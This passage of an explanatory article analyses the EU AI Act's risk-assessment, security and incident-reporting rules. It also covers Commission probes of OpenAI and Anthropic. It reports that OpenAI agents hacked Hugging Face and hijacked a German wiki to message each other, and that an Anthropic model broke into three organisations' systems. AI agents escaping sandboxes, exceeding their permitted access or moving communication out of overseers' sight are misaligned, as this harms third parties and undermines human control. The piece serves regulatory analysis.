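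Independent testers must evaluate the model too, unless it is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or the company has searched for qualified testers and found none. Samwald and colleagues thus require precautions against most of the faults that UK AISI has found in its own tests.

Next, the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It can give a probability and a sum in euros, or just a word such as "moderate", which an outsider would struggle to check.

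The company compares the results with acceptance levels it set in advance. For cyber offence, these must include measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model hasn't reached. One tier might be completing an attack on an undefended network, and the next doing so against active defenders. OpenAI has placed its GPT-6.2 models at the highest level for hacking in its own policy, so a developer in that position would have to define a higher tier to follow the chapter. The company must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something.

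If the risk is unacceptable, the company can't go ahead. It has to add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, and assess it again. The safeguards could include using filters, training the model to refuse harmful requests, or giving access only to vetted users.

The acceptance levels are the weakest part of the procedure, because the company decides how much risk is acceptable. It has to justify its decision, but the regulator has no official level to compare with the company's. China, by contrast, sets fixed pass marks.

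The chapter is more exact about theft. A company must protect the model against insiders and against a group roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. Many developers' own policies describe attackers far more vaguely. A state intelligence agency could bring much greater resources, but the company has to plan for such an agency only if it is among the "other expected threat actors". The required measures include encrypting the model's files, checking the backgrounds of staff who can reach them, and running the model in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to stop it from getting out. A thief would have little reason to steal a model less capable than one that anyone can already download, and such models are exempt.

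By the time the model goes on sale, the company must normally send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. In it, the company explains why it considers the risk acceptable and what would change its mind. The report includes all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. If something went wrong in 10% of runs, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of five random examples would show it, though the AI Office can ask for more. Companies may redact whatever their own country's national security laws require them to, which could keep the results of classified American tests from European officials.

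After release, the company must monitor how people use the model. It must also update the report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable and has changed. If the model contributes to a serious incident, the company must send an initial report on the incident within a few days.

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
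| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The time limit starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its models poorly may get more time.

### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, and order a company to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also fine a company just for blocking an evaluation, according to a lawyer quoted by The Next Web.

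*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how an evaluation works. The European Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, including the model's files and source code. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company can't see what the testers are trying. These powers are much stronger than UK AISI's, at least on paper.

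The Commission can do the tests itself or use outside experts, whom it can choose from a standing list, appoint from its Scientific Panel, or hire under contract. When judging whether experts are independent, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in the previous 12 months. This precaution is reasonable but may make recruitment harder, because working with developers is one of the main ways to gain experience of testing unreleased models.

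Under the regulation, the Commission can temporarily stop a company from offering a model in urgent cases, even before it opens formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence that the company broke the law and a risk of serious damage. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, argued instead in an interview with MLex (2026) that the AI Office can't keep a model off the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. He also argued that a ban might not matter if the model remained available on the internet, which is a stronger argument, especially for open-weight models.

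The Commission has few people to do this work. Agence Europe reported in June that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The chapter's drafters had wanted a safety unit of 100, and recommended copying UK AISI's higher pay and faster hiring. The Commission can also call on the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and on the Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts, whose formal warnings can lead to an evaluation. Before its new powers took effect, the Commission had to negotiate for access to models, as others do. The EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, The Next Web reports.

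### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of the new powers concerns the incidents in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three organisations. By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, according to MLex.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said officials were asking companies about outside evaluation, how they monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The questions are mostly about how the companies control and check their models rather than what the models can do. OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

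OpenAI also filed an incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over to send each other messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the takeover happened in the spring and that the Commission wouldn't say when it received the report. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported the incident promptly without knowing that date and when the company found out.

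On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could begin that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, so it has not found that either company broke the law.

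### Does the law cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies' best defence may be Article 2(8) of the Act. As quoted by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, it exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Scannell told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing, and that it would be a stretch to say an agent had entered service by escaping. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, also thinks the exemption probably puts the attack outside the Act's reporting rules.

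A Commission official, speaking anonymously, replied that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, and that the Hugging Face attack affected customers in the EU.

This would let the Commission act on the worst cases, but it is an awkward basis for a duty to assess risks in advance. If the Act applies only once a model escapes, the developer had no duty under it to check the sandbox beforehand. Two companies could run equally careless tests, and only the one whose model escaped would face an investigation.

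The Commission also told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as putting it on the market, an argument that avoids this problem. Apollo Research similarly argues that the Act can apply once a developer deploys a system internally. If OpenAI's staff were already using the models for everyday work, the exemption might have ended before the attack, even though no customer could buy them. The argument is much weaker if OpenAI was only testing them.

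The exemption also does not cover testing in the real world. This limit could help the Commission if a company knowingly gave its agents access to live systems, but these two companies had meant to keep their tests contained.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said the Commission's plan to decide case by case was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption is as broad as Scannell believes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, argued that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for agents that escape. His argument is a good reason to want the law to cover those agents, but it doesn't show that the current wording covers them.

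The wording seems to favour Scannell's argument when a company was only testing a model. If he is right, the Commission can inspect a model in great detail once it is on sale but can't police the earlier tests, during which developers often switch off the safeguards.
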